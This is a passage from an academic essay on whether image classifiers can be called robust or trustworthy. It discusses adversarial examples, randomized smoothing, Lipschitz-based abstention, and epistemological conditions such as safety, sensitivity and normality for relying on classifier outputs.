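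This two-level condition avoids collapse, but it holds for *every* classifier, because its derivation uses only the error rate. It is therefore vacuous as a robustness requirement, and redundant if we also require at least 97% accuracy. It can still be useful, for example to a hospital that knows its patients differ from those in the test data in at most 2% of cases. It does not help with the stickers, because no photograph shows a sign both with and without them, so the distance between the two distributions is 1. Slight noise has nearly the same effect. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that natural images and moderately noisy copies of them form distributions that hardly overlap.

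Kawamoto's relation has the reverse problem, because high accuracy on one test set guarantees nothing about nearby test sets. A test set that contains only input 24 has an accuracy of 100%, but moving that input one step to 25 reduces the accuracy to zero. If nearness depends on how far inputs move, the stronger condition must include a margin of distance. Suppose that 97% of the inputs have no error within 2ε. After any alteration of up to ε, these inputs still have no error within ε. Each further alteration can reduce the margin again.

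In Pichler and Tagliaferri's logic, ℛφ implies ℛℛφ, so applying ℛ again uses up no margin. But openness alone doesn't determine how large a change is safe.

Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, measure a separate margin for each prediction. Their classifiers estimate the joint probability of each class and the observed features, then choose the most probable class. The margin is the smallest change to the estimated distribution that could alter this choice. Suppose a patient's features have a joint probability of 0.05 with "ill" and 0.03 with "healthy". Moving 0.01 from the first to the second produces a tie, so the prediction is stable under any smaller change in total variation. In their experiments, mainly with naive Bayes, a simple classifier, such margins still indicated which predictions were reliable when training data were scarce or came from a different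 distribution, and did so better than measures of uncertainty.

### Abstaining near the boundary

The same pattern works for single inputs if the classifier may abstain. Leino and colleagues call a classifier globally robust if, for any two inputs within ε of each other, it gives both the same label or abstains on at least one. So if the classifier outputs p for one input, it outputs p or abstains for every input within ε. This is weaker than requiring p for every such input, so the chain stops at the first abstention.

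Suppose the classifier on the row is modified to abstain on any input with a neighbour that originally had a different output. It then abstains on inputs 24, 25, 26, 50 and 51 and labels the other 95 correctly. This removes the mistake on input 25, but only because it was isolated. If the original classifier had been wrong on inputs 24 to 26, the modified one would abstain on 23, 24, 26 and 27 but still give the wrong label on 25.

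In a neural network, one can decide when to abstain by bounding how fast the scores change. A *Lipschitz constant* of a score is a number K such that the score changes by at most K for each unit of distance. Suppose the network gives its highest score, y_j, to label j. Within a distance of ε, this score can fall by at most K_jε, and the score y_i of a rival label can rise by at most K_iε. Leino and colleagues therefore add an output for abstaining, whose score is the highest value of

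y_i + (K_i + K_j)ε

among the rivals. If y_j is higher than this, no alteration within ε can change the label. For example, let the two highest scores be 8 and 5, and let every constant be 2. With ε at 0.5, the score for abstaining is 7 and the network answers. With ε at 1, it is 9 and the network abstains.

Checking each answer over a distance of ε/2 is enough to separate different labels by more than ε. If two inputs at most ε apart had different labels, the original network would have to give both labels to their midpoint, which is within ε/2 of each input.

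Such a check is of little use for an ordinary network, whose scores may change too fast. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, Leino and colleagues computed an upper bound of about 12 million on the Lipschitz constant. They therefore train with the extra output in place and treat abstaining as an error, which penalizes scores that change faster than necessary. This training reduced the bound to about 16.

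*An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) proves that letting a classifier abstain makes robust classification possible in a setting where classifiers that cannot abstain face a hardness result. But it also warns that a classifier that abstains too often will answer "don't know" to ordinary pictures and become trivial.

In *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) aim to guarantee that answers are correct as well as stable. Their *robustly-reliable* learner either abstains or gives a label with a radius η (eta). Under one of their definitions of success, the label is guaranteed to be the original input's true label if someone altered that input by less than η.

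The learner starts with a family of possible rules and keeps those that fit all the training examples. It answers only where the remaining rules agree, and the radius is the distance over which they keep agreeing on that label. Suppose the true rule is a single cut-off between 0 and 1, and the training examples are "yes" at 0.3 and "no" at 0.7. All remaining rules give "yes" up to 0.3, so the answer at 0.1 has a radius of 0.2. At 0.5 they disagree, so the learner abstains. The guarantee depends on the true rule belonging to the chosen family, which is hard to check for photographs.

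### From many noisy copies to every input within a radius

Randomized smoothing combines a threshold with a guarantee for every nearby input. Cohen and colleagues start with any classifier f and build a new one, g. To classify a picture, g considers copies of it with normally distributed noise and outputs the label that f gives most often. If f gives this label to a share of at least p of the copies, where p is above one half, then g outputs the same label at every distance below

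R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, and a share p of a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58 in straight-line distance.

In the proof, the worst case among all classifiers f that give the label to 99% of the copies is one with a flat boundary directly in the path of the movement, because the label's share then falls the most when the picture moves. Since 99% of the copies lie on the near side, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations away, and the label keeps its majority until the picture reaches the boundary. Cohen and colleagues also show that the radius cannot be made larger without knowing more about f, because for any larger shift some classifier with the same shares would change g's output.

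A share of 99% at one input thus guarantees a majority at every input within 0.58. The guarantee is stronger for closer inputs. In the worst case, the share falls to about 91% at a distance of 0.25 and to two thirds at 0.47. So a behaviour that passes a threshold of 0.99 at one input passes a threshold of 2/3 at every input closer than 0.47. As with total variation, the threshold at the original input is stricter than the one guaranteed nearby.

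The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier g, not the original f. Even on the unaltered picture, f may be wrong, because a single picture has zero probability under the bell curve. The noisy copies are also typically much further from the picture than the inputs the guarantee covers. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours consists of 150,528 numbers, so noise with a σ of 0.25 typically has a length of about 97, while the guarantee covers a radius of 0.58. Measuring f's accuracy under noise and then deploying f itself therefore gives no guarantee against small attacks.

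The program must estimate the shares from a sample. To certify a radius of 0.58 with 99.9% confidence, about 690 noisy copies must all receive the same label. Even if 100,000 copies all agree, the certified radius is only about 0.95. A result that combines several certified outputs is guaranteed within the smallest of their radii, but the chances that each certificate is false add up, to as much as 10% for 100 certificates at 99.9% confidence each.

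The program abstains when the vote is too close to decide. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it abstained on 12% of pictures when it used 100 copies of each and on 1% when it used 10,000. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make it abstain more often by changing a picture, even within the certified radius, so that the vote is nearly tied.

The following results are from 2019 for ImageNet and 2021 for the other datasets. The last column gives the share of pictures that the method both classified correctly and certified.

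| Method | Dataset | Radius | Correct | Correct and certified | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | MNIST | 1.58 | 97.0% | 62.8% | Leino and colleagues |
| Lipschitz bound | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 77.0% | 58.4% | Leino and colleagues |
| Smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 74.1% | 64.2% | Leino and colleagues |
| Smoothing | ImageNet | 0.5 | 67% | 49% | Cohen and colleagues |
| Smoothing | ImageNet | 1.0 | 57% | 37% | Cohen and colleagues |
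| Smoothing | ImageNet | 3.0 | 44% | 12% | Cohen and colleagues |

On CIFAR-10, smoothing certified more pictures than the Lipschitz bound, but it took about ten hours for the whole test set, compared with less than half a second. Both methods were less accurate than an ordinary network of the same design, which classified 85.7% of the pictures correctly.

The radii are also small. A change of length 1 can shift 1,000 pixel values by only 8 of the 255 brightness steps each. A sticker that shifts 1,000 values by half the brightness range makes a change of length 16, which is larger than any radius in the table.

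## Which nearby cases should count

Testing robustness to stickers requires a different set of nearby cases from testing robustness to faint noise, and the choice of set can change whether the same classifier counts as robust. On the row of 100 inputs, the output p at input 23 persists in every case one step away. If cases two steps away also count, it does not persist, because the classifier is wrong about input 25. If input 25 is a picture that no camera could take, we might leave it out, and then the classifier makes no mistakes.

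Hornischer leaves the phrase "relevantly similar" open because its meaning depends on the use. For a language model, similar prompts may be those with the same meaning. For a program that decides on loans, similar applications may be those that differ only in the applicant's gender or disability status. That choice rests on a view about fairness and has little to do with distance. Freiesleben and Grote add that attacks matter a great deal for a self-driving car but not at all for an epidemiologist who estimates the spread of a virus.

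The purpose narrows the choice of nearby cases but does not settle it. Epistemologists face the same difficulty when they say that a belief "could not easily have been false", since they have to specify which possibilities could easily have occurred.

### Safety, sensitivity and adherence

Suppose that a user believes whatever the classifier outputs, and that it correctly outputs p. Three conditions test whether the user's belief is more than lucky:

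- *Safety*: in every nearby case where the classifier outputs p, the true label is p.
- *Sensitivity*: in the closest case where the true label is not p, the classifier does not output p.
- *Adherence*: in every nearby case where the true label is p, the classifier outputs p.

Sensitivity and adherence come from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. All three conditions hold the method fixed, so they cover only cases in which the user relies on the same classifier.

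The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example from David Lewis to explain why safety and sensitivity differ, even though they look like contrapositives of each other. If Olga would still have gone to the party had Boris gone, it does not follow that Boris would have stayed away had Olga stayed away, because he might have gone gladly without her. Safety depends only on nearby cases, whereas sensitivity depends on the nearest cases where p is false, however far away they are.

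Some versions of safety apply to the method and not just to one belief. In the encyclopedia's example, Pat draws cards from a hat and believes whatever is written on them. The first card reads that oranges are fruits, and the second that America is a province of Australia. Her first belief is true and could hardly have been false, but she does not seem to know it, because her method could easily have given her a false belief. For a classifier, *safety of the method* therefore requires the output to be correct in every nearby case, whatever that output is.

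The row shows how much these conditions differ. We count the cases one step away as nearby and compare our classifier, which is wrong only on input 25, with one that is wrong only on input 51, where it outputs p.

| Condition | Correct outputs that fail if the mistake is on 25 | Correct outputs that fail if the mistake is on 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | none | 50 |
| Sensitivity | none | 1 to 50 |
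| Adherence | 24 and 26 | 52 |
| Safety of the method | 24 and 26 | 50 and 52 |

Input 51 is the closest "not p" case to every input from 1 to 50, so a mistake there makes all fifty outputs insensitive, even the one on input 1. If the mistake were on input 75 instead, every correct output would be sensitive. Sensitivity thus gives all the weight to one case.

Safety of the method is equivalent to safety and adherence together when there are two labels, but it is stricter when there are more. Suppose the classifier outputs "panda" in the actual case but would mistake a nearby cat for a fox. The "panda" output can still satisfy both safety and adherence, but the method is unsafe.

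Safety of the method allows a correct change of output at a class boundary, which uniform robustness forbids. But if every correct output must have only correct outputs nearby, the chain argument applies again, and a classifier must be right on all connected inputs or on none. A classifier that makes some errors can pass only if those errors fall outside the cases that count as nearby, so the choice of those cases matters a great deal.

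### A panda that becomes a gibbon

In Kawamoto's example, adding faint noise to a photograph changed a network's output from "panda" to "gibbon". The user's belief about the original photograph was true, but was it safe?

The belief was safe on the narrow definition, which counts only nearby cases where the network outputs "panda". In all of them, the photograph shows a panda. The altered photograph does not count against the belief, because in that case the user believes something else. The belief was probably sensitive too. The closest case without a panda might be a photograph of the empty enclosure, which the network would presumably not label "panda".

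This result does not depend on the details of the network. If every nearby case has the same true label, then any correct output is safe, however erratically the classifier behaves on the other cases. Most research on attacks considers changes that leave the true label alone, and for those changes narrow safety requires nothing beyond a correct output.

The network violates adherence, since the altered photograph still shows a panda and the network no longer outputs "panda". It also violates safety of the method, because its output, "gibbon", is false. Kawamoto's requirement that the network keep recognizing altered pandas is a version of adherence that allows a share of errors.

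Hornischer draws an analogy between his principle that trustworthy behaviour is robust and the safety condition on knowledge. The panda example shows the limits of the analogy, because robustness requires the output to persist, while safety requires only that the output be true wherever it persists. For changes that preserve the label, robustness is much closer to adherence.

Adherence also has a weakness, because it counts having no belief, or giving no answer, as a failure. The encyclopedia describes someone who sees a car coming down the road but might easily have turned to look at a squirrel instead. She would then have had no belief about the car, but that hardly shows that she doesn't know about it now. Similarly, a network that abstained on the altered panda would violate adherence but not safety of the method. If a wrong answer is worse than no answer, safety of the method is the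 better condition.

### Healthy lungs with the wrong background

In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) argues that a classifier deserves trust only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, and he explains this knowledge in terms of safety. His main example is a network that detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays, from a study by DeGrave and colleagues. The training X-rays of patients with Covid came from one public collection and those of patients without it from another. The collections differed in other ways, such as the amount of space above the patients' shoulders, and the network learned to use these differences.

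Suppose the network correctly outputs "Covid" for a patient. Vandenburgh counts a case with the same background but healthy lungs as nearby. If the network would still output "Covid" in that case, the original output was unsafe. DeGrave and colleagues made such images by combining healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients, and the network performed worse on them. Narrow safety detects this error, although it missed the one in the panda example, because here the correct output changes while the network's output stays the same.

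Using an irrelevant feature does not by itself make an output unsafe. Vandenburgh imagines a program that receives two numbers, x and y, each 0 or 1, and must report x. It computes z = x + 0.3xy and reports 1 if z exceeds 0.5. The value of y affects z, but z is 0 when x is 0 and at least 1 when x is 1, so the program never errs.

Sensitivity also handles the X-ray well. The closest case in which the patient does not have Covid presumably has the same posture, machine and hospital, and a network that relies on these would still output "Covid". Unlike safety, sensitivity does not require anyone to decide how far the nearby cases extend. However, it puts all the weight on a single case, and it does not respect logical consequence. A user may sensitively believe that a sign is a stop sign. It follows that the sign is not a speed-limit sign that someone has doctored to make the network output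 "stop". But if it were, the network would output "stop" and the user would still believe that it was not such a sign, so this second belief is insensitive. Nozick accepted the corresponding result for knowledge, that someone can know one thing, and know that another follows from it, without knowing the other.

Vandenburgh proposes that a possibility counts as nearby if it is probable enough given the network's output. Suppose a network outputs "Covid" for everyone with Covid or SARS and for nobody else. SARS accounts for about 1% of the "Covid" outputs in a hospital with 100 Covid patients for each SARS patient, and a third in a hospital with two Covid patients for each SARS patient. With a cut-off of 5%, SARS counts as nearby only in the second hospital. Every correct "Covid" output is therefore safe in the first hospital and none is safe in the second, although the network and perhaps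 even the image are the same.

It makes sense for the verdict to depend on the hospital, but the proposal has two problems. First, it is redundant in this example, because it only tests whether at least 95% of the local "Covid" outputs are correct. Second, the verdict also depends on how we describe the possibilities. If we divide the second hospital's SARS patients into twenty equal groups by age, each group accounts for less than 2% of the outputs, so none counts as nearby and the outputs count as safe again.

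Vandenburgh also denies that safety requires resistance to every possible attack. A good liar or a mule painted to look like a zebra can deceive us, but we can still learn from testimony and visits to the zoo if such deception is unlikely. On his view, a hospital may therefore either make its network harder to fool or control who can alter the images. He accepts that such control is not possible for pictures on social media, where some users have good reason to evade facial recognition.

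### Five ways to limit the cases

The proposals for limiting the cases exclude different errors.

| Limit | Cases that count | Examples of errors it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | inputs within a fixed distance | errors caused by stickers, or by a patient who stands a little to one side |
| Realistic inputs | pictures that a camera could take | labels for random static |
| Typical inputs | what the system is likely to receive in use | errors on an overturned school bus |
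| Same method | cases where the user forms the belief in the same way | depends on how one describes the method |
| Normal conditions | cases that need no special explanation | errors due to sabotage or a broken camera |

A limit on pixel distance is easy to set before anyone runs the classifier, so knowledge of its errors need not influence the choice, but that doesn't make it the right limit. Vandenburgh points out that a patient could easily have stood a few centimetres to one side, which may change the pixel values a great deal. In an extreme case, shifting a picture made of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, by one column turns almost every black pixel white and almost every white pixel black. Conversely, a hacker might replace a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of one that shows Covid. The pixel distance between the copy and the original Covid X-ray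 is zero, even though much would have to be different for the swap to happen.

*Counterfactuals Without Worlds* (2026) makes a related point about explanations that show rejected applicants which small changes would have led to acceptance. A set of feature values that flips the output shows how the model behaves, but it takes a further argument to show that the applicant's situation could have been different in that way.

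Limiting the cases to realistic inputs removes pictures that nobody will ever take, and people can judge realism without seeing the classifier's outputs. Many errors remain, however. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, describes an experiment by Alcorn and colleagues in which a network recognized vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misclassified 97% of possible poses. It labelled an overturned school bus as a snowplow. Other networks have labelled an unaltered photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana. The altered panda looks realistic too, so this limit does not clearly exclude it.

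Overturned buses are rare, so one might count only inputs that are typical in use. We can identify these by recording what the system receives, again without checking its outputs. The record has to come from where the system is used, though. Freiesleben and Grote mention a network that matched eye specialists in diagnosing diabetic eye disease but could not grade many images from clinics in Thailand because of the lighting. Typical inputs also change over time. Buijsman notes that programs that had accurately predicted demand for products became unreliable when the pandemic changed what people bought.

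### Buijsman's case for small ranges

Buijsman writes about reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. He argues that no image classifier is reliable over all possible inputs, yet people can sometimes form justified beliefs by relying on one. Justification must therefore depend on reliability over a smaller range of inputs.

He does not want that range to consist of typical inputs. One of his examples is a set of programs that inferred gender from photographs of faces, with accuracy around 99% for white men and as low as 65.3% for the group on which they did worst. An average over typical inputs misdescribes one group or the other. Suppose a program with these two figures receives equal numbers of pictures from both groups. Its overall accuracy is about 82%, so if we require 90%, even the outputs for white men fail. If white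 men make up 80% of the pictures, its overall accuracy is about 92%, and all outputs pass, including those for the group on which it errs about a third of the time.

Buijsman instead counts cases where the input is similar to the actual one, allowing only plausible changes, and the content is similar too. If the output is "hammer", we should look at similar pictures that the classifier labels "hammer" and at similar pictures that show a hammer. The first group reveals false alarms, which are also the concern of safety, and the second reveals misses, which are the concern of adherence. But Buijsman asks only that most of the results be correct, because he is concerned with justification, which is less demanding than knowledge. He can therefore count adversarial pictures as nearby cases without concluding that a single one makes the classifier unreliable.

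This is more informative than an overall average, but someone has to decide what "similar" means. For data such as loan applications, Buijsman cites a distance that divides the difference in each feature by that feature's typical spread. If incomes typically lie $10,000 from the median and ages ten years from it, a difference of $5,000 counts as much as one of five years. This rule uses only the data, so knowing where the classifier errs cannot bias it. Similarity is harder to define for faces, because a measure that ignored skin colour would put both groups in one range and produce the same misleading average. Buijsman's verdict on the gender programs is convincing largely because we already know that their accuracy differs between these groups.

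### The same method

Epistemologists usually count only cases in which the person forms the belief by the same method, but it is hard to say how specifically to describe that method. If the method is "believing what this program outputs", every possible input counts, including static. Buijsman argues that most existing accounts of method lead to this broad description, since a user who sees only the output does the same thing whatever the picture was.

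Some examples favour narrower descriptions of methods. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who looks at a pencil on a desk and walks backwards until it is a blur. If looking from nearby and looking from far away were the same method, her mistakes at a distance would undermine what she knows when she stands beside the desk. Williamson describes methods very narrowly. He holds that drinking pure water and drinking secretly poisoned water are different bases for believing that one's water is pure.

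By the same reasoning, relying on a network to label an untouched photograph and relying on it to label a doctored one might be different methods. We could then dismiss the altered panda as irrelevant without appealing to distance or probability. But nothing obvious stops us from also distinguishing photographs with a yellow shovel from those without one. Buijsman raises this objection to James Beebe's proposal to divide a method by every factor that affects its chance of success. Dividing methods this finely eventually leaves one type with only correct results and another with only errors. Every correct output then comes from a perfectly reliable method, so the requirement is vacuous.

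### Normal conditions

Normality accounts give a different reason for ignoring an error. According to the philosopher Martin Smith, a case is abnormal if it would call for a special explanation. Every particular result of a fair lottery is improbable, but none needs an explanation beyond the draw itself. A lamp that stays dark when someone presses the switch does need one, such as a blown bulb, even though lamps fail far more often than any one lottery result occurs. Jeremy Goodman and Bernhard Salow similarly hold that a person can know that a possibility is not actual if it is sufficiently less normal than her own situation.

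Normality accounts preserve closure because they depend on what is true in *every* sufficiently normal case. They tolerate error because they exclude abnormal cases, however probable. They therefore provide a principled reason to exclude errors from the nearby cases, which the attempt to restore joining lacked.

It is not obvious which conditions are normal for a classifier. Buijsman examines Peter Graham's view that normal conditions are those in which a process acquired its function. For a network, this suggests cases like those in its training data. But the people who collect the data may overlook normal cases. This choice also makes the network look more reliable than it is, because networks usually do well on cases that resemble their training data. The designers' intentions are no better as a guide, since designers may hope for more than the system can do or, as with the language model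 GPT-3, be surprised by how much it can do.

If someone computed the noise and added it to the panda image to fool the network, the case calls for an explanation, namely that there was an attacker. Where attacks are rare, a normality account can exclude the case as abnormal.

The same pixel values could also arise from random noise in the camera. This is extremely improbable, but so is every other exact pattern of noise, and normality is not supposed to depend on probability. If camera noise of that size is normal, the harmful pattern seems as normal as any other, just as one lottery result is as normal as the next. There would then be a normal case in which the "panda" output does not persist. Requiring every input's output to persist in all normal cases therefore brings back the uniform requirement, with normal noise in place of ε.

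A defender could reply that a noise pattern that happens to fit the network's weaknesses does call for an explanation, because it is a remarkable coincidence, like a series of coin tosses that spells out a message in code. But we can recognize this coincidence only if we know which patterns fool the network, so the defender would be excluding the pattern because the network misclassifies it.

Even when an attack is clearly abnormal, that does not always excuse the failure. A lock that opens to a hairpin is defective even if most people use the key, because locks are meant to resist abnormal treatment, as are programs that screen images for forgeries. The excuse is better for a program that sorts one person's holiday photographs, which nobody has a reason to attack. Abnormality can explain why the attacker is to blame and not the program, but passengers also need to know whether their car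 will stop if someone has put stickers on a stop sign.

### Choosing cases without looking at the errors

Any classifier can pass a robustness test if its owner may afterwards remove the cases it gets wrong. Buijsman therefore requires that we determine the range of cases independently of whether the process is reliable over it. He takes an example from Jack Lyons of a person who multiplies numbers by adding them. For positive whole numbers, this gives the right answer only for 2 × 2. The method is always right if the range contains only that case, but it is right in just one case out of nine if each number can be 1, 2 or 3.

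Williamson accepts some circularity. On his view, whether two cases are similar enough depends partly on whether we are inclined to say that the person knows, so nobody can apply safety as a test without already having a view about knowledge. This is acceptable for his purpose, which is to describe the structure of knowledge, but it is little help to an inspector deciding whether to approve a classifier. If she must judge the classifier's outputs trustworthy before she can select the nearby cases, those cases cannot support her judgement.

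DeGrave and colleagues used information about what influenced their network to construct images on which it was likely to fail. An inspector can search this way and still choose cases independently if her rule for admitting them does not refer to the failures. She might decide in advance to admit any combination of lungs and background that could occur in a hospital, then search these combinations for errors as cleverly as she can. She would still have to defend the rule. Vandenburgh acknowledges a similar difficulty for networks that identify animals, since animals and their surroundings do not vary independently, and it may be unclear which combinations should count.

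Attackers make independence harder to achieve for typical inputs, because they choose inputs on which the classifier errs. A harmful pattern that would never arise by chance can become common once somebody discovers it. Loan applicants can have a similar effect without meaning to cause errors, if they learn which features make approval more likely and change their applications to match. A record of past inputs will not show which cases will be typical after such a discovery. But an inspector can ask what an attacker is able to do, for example how much of a stop sign a few stickers can cover, or whether anyone outside the hospital can alter an X-ray. She can use the answers to set the range before she knows anything about the network's mistakes.

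## What the weakened requirements still explain

People hoped that robustness would explain why we should not trust a correct output if a tiny change would have made it wrong, why someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock does not know the time, and why steady success is no accident. Requiring a classifier to be right in every nearby case offers an explanation of each. It is less clear that requiring it to be right in most of them does, even if an inspector has chosen the nearby cases fairly.

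### Rare errors can be very close

A classifier can be right about almost every noisy copy of a picture and still be wrong about one that looks identical to it. To see how, suppose that the decision boundary near the picture is flat, and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across, and this part follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ. If a share μ (mu) of the noisy copies end up on the wrong side, with μ below one half, the distance from the picture to the nearest error is

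d = σ × |Φ⁻¹(μ)|.

This is the radius from randomized smoothing, because a flat boundary was the worst case in that proof. The radius does not depend on the number of pixel values, n, but a typical noisy copy lies σ√n from the original. For a colour photograph with 150,528 values, that is about 388σ.

| Share of noisy copies misclassified | Distance to nearest error | The same, if σ is 0.25 | How many times closer than a typical noisy copy |
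|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33σ | 0.58 | 167 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ | 1.19 | 82 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00σ | 1.50 | 65 |
| 1 in 10²¹ | 9.5σ | 2.38 | 41 |

At an error rate of one in a million, a change of length 1.19 is enough to cause an error. Spread evenly over the photograph, it shifts each value by less than one of the 255 brightness steps, whereas the noise typically shifts each value by dozens. Making errors rarer increases this length very little. Doubling it would require reducing the error rate to one in a billion trillion, which nobody could confirm by sampling.

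Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested how well this formula fits real networks. For pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to those for a flat boundary. An adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted. Ford and colleagues conclude that errors so close to clean pictures should not surprise us, given how often the same networks fail in noise.

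The formula is less dependable for a single picture. A network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of one panda photograph "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, that rate would put it at a distance of 0.246. The researchers found an error at 0.189 when they aimed for a particular label, and at 0.024 when they accepted any wrong label.

They also apply the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for classifiers with boundaries of any shape. If a classifier errs on a share μ of the noisy copies, at least half of the noisy copies lie within σ|Φ⁻¹(μ)| of an error. This limits the distance to an error from the *noisy* copies, but not from the original picture.

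Suppose that an artificial classifier is right about everything within a distance of 97.4 from the original photograph and wrong about everything beyond. With σ at 0.25, about 1% of the noisy copies fall outside that distance. No small change to the original causes an error, but a typical noisy copy, at a distance of 97.0, is only about 0.4 from one. Errors on noisy copies therefore prove that noisy pictures have errors nearby, but they are only evidence that clean pictures do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, urges similar caution about arguments from high-dimensional geometry. Real pictures may occupy a small and structured part of the space, and geometry alone probably does not explain practical attacks.

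Later experiments confirm that random testing can miss close errors. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, researchers attacked a standard ImageNet network and succeeded on 94.2% of the pictures. For each of these pictures, they then tried 2,000 random changes up to ten times as large as the smallest successful attack. Only 2.5% of the pictures were misclassified even once.

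This is compatible with Ford and colleagues' findings, because their noise was much longer relative to the attacks. With a flat boundary and pictures of this size, noise has to be about 167 times as long as the smallest attack before 1% of the copies fail. If the noise were only ten times as long as the smallest attack, errors would be practically impossible with a flat boundary. The few errors that did occur suggest that some boundaries bend towards the picture, or that the attack missed closer errors.

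Ford and colleagues also expect robustness to noise and robustness to attacks to improve together. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues mainly supports the claim that improving robustness to attacks also improves robustness to noise. Evidence for the reverse is mixed. Ford and colleagues found that training on noise moderately reduced vulnerability to attack. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* reports no significant reduction in its CIFAR-10 experiments, even with large noise, and a considerable loss of accuracy.

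### When frequency is enough

A defender of thresholds can reply that camera noise does not steer pictures towards errors. If noise makes a car misread one picture in a million, that rate is the same however close the nearest error is. Closeness matters when something steers the input towards the error, as an attacker does. On this view, an output that a tiny change would reverse is untrustworthy only if such a change is likely. Vandenburgh took this position on attacks.

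The reply is convincing where nobody has a reason to attack, but not for stop signs, which anyone can reach. Even an attacker who knows nothing about the network can exploit a small error rate if she can make enough attempts. If one random pattern in a million causes an error, she has a 63% chance of finding at least one error by trying a million of them.

The reply also requires that the noise in the test resemble the changes that will occur in use. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noisy pictures, and it was 57% accurate under severe noise. On the published version of the same benchmark, which stores its noisy pictures as compressed files, its accuracy fell to 10%, although people can hardly see the difference and nobody had designed the compression to cause errors. In one example, the network labelled a noisy picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence and labelled the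 compressed version "submarine".

Other ordinary changes also caused errors. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 55% accurate on pictures with severely altered contrast, compared with 85% for an ordinary network. Its robustness to one kind of noise came with less robustness to a change that bad lighting might produce.

A classifier's error rate in random noise can still be useful evidence of whether it resists attacks. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective. These defences had only made errors harder for standard attacks to find, and none improved accuracy in noise, so a quick test with random noise would have raised suspicion earlier. But the test is not conclusive, since one adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small attacks without becoming more accurate in noise.

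### A clock that sticks for three minutes

The stopped clock is an easier case for a threshold requirement. In Vandenburgh's version, the clock has stopped at 8:14 and someone happens to look at it at 8:14. She could easily have looked a little earlier or later. If we count each minute from 7:44 to 8:44 as a nearby case, the clock is right in one case out of 61. Requiring truth in most nearby cases therefore excludes her belief, just as requiring it in all of them does.

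A clock that stops only briefly is a harder case. Suppose it runs normally until 8:14, sticks there for three minutes, and then jumps to 8:17. Someone who looks at 8:14 gets the right time from a clock that has just stopped. Over the same hour, the clock is wrong only at 8:15 and 8:16, so it is right in 97% of cases and passes a 95% threshold, even though the person who looked at 8:14 was right by luck.

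The result changes if we count only the cases in which she forms the same belief, as narrow safety does. The clock shows 8:14 during three of the minutes and is right in one of them, so her belief fails even if we require truth only in most cases.

The same choice matters for a label that a classifier rarely uses. Suppose a network outputs "ambulance" for ten pictures out of 10,000, six of these outputs are wrong, and it makes no other mistakes. It is 99.94% accurate, but an "ambulance" output is more likely to be wrong than right. A weakened requirement can explain why we should not rely on that output if it averages over the "ambulance" outputs rather than all the network's outputs.

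### Nearly all cases and a lottery ticket

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard, a leading defender of safety, once accepted a similar weakening. In *Epistemic Luck* (2005), he proposed that a belief is safe if it is true in all or nearly all nearby worlds where the person forms it in the same way. Under this definition, errors in a few nearby worlds do not rule out knowledge.

It also seems too permissive. Suppose that someone holds one of ten million lottery tickets. The draw has taken place, and she believes that her ticket has lost, but only because the odds against it are so long; she has not heard the result. Most people say that she does not *know* that it has lost, which is a separate question from whether she may accept it, the subject of the lottery paradox. But if every outcome of the draw counts as equally nearby, her belief is true in all but one case in ten million. If truth in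 nearly all nearby cases is enough, the requirement gives no reason to deny that she knows.

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, defends the usual verdict by imagining that an acquaintance tears up your lottery ticket after thinking only about the odds, without looking at the results. You would be appalled, and you would say that they did not know the ticket had lost. They could, however, have learned this from a respected newspaper.

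Raising the threshold does not distinguish the newspaper's readers from the ticket-holder. Suppose the newspaper misprints one football score in 100,000. Any threshold that lets its readers know the scores will also let the ticket-holder know that she has lost, since she is wrong far less often. The difference between the two cases must come from something other than the frequency of error.

Pritchard attributes the difference to how close the possible errors are. In *Anti-Luck Epistemology* (2007), he requires a safe belief to be true in most nearby worlds and in *all* of the very closest ones. For the ticket to win, only a few coloured balls would have to fall differently, so a world where it wins is very close, however improbable, and the ticket-holder's belief is unsafe. More would have to go wrong for a respected newspaper to print an error, because it takes precautions against them,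 so the reader's belief can still be safe.

For classifiers, this reply suggests an inner zone with no errors and an outer zone with few. On the row of 100 inputs, suppose the inner zone extends one step, the outer zone extends ten, and "nearly all" means 90%. If the classifier's only mistake is to output p on input 51, its output on input 50 is unsafe because the mistake lies in the inner zone. Its output on input 49 is safe because 12 of the 13 "p" outputs within ten steps are correct.

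The definition is attractive because it treats errors differently according to how close they are, but random testing fails in the inner zone. For the photograph with an error rate of one in a million, the nearest error was 1.19 away, while the noisy copies were 97 away. Checking the inner zone would require a method that covers every input in it, such as randomized smoothing or a Lipschitz bound. And if *every* correct output must have an inner zone without any wrong outputs, the chain argument applies again, with steps the size of that zone.

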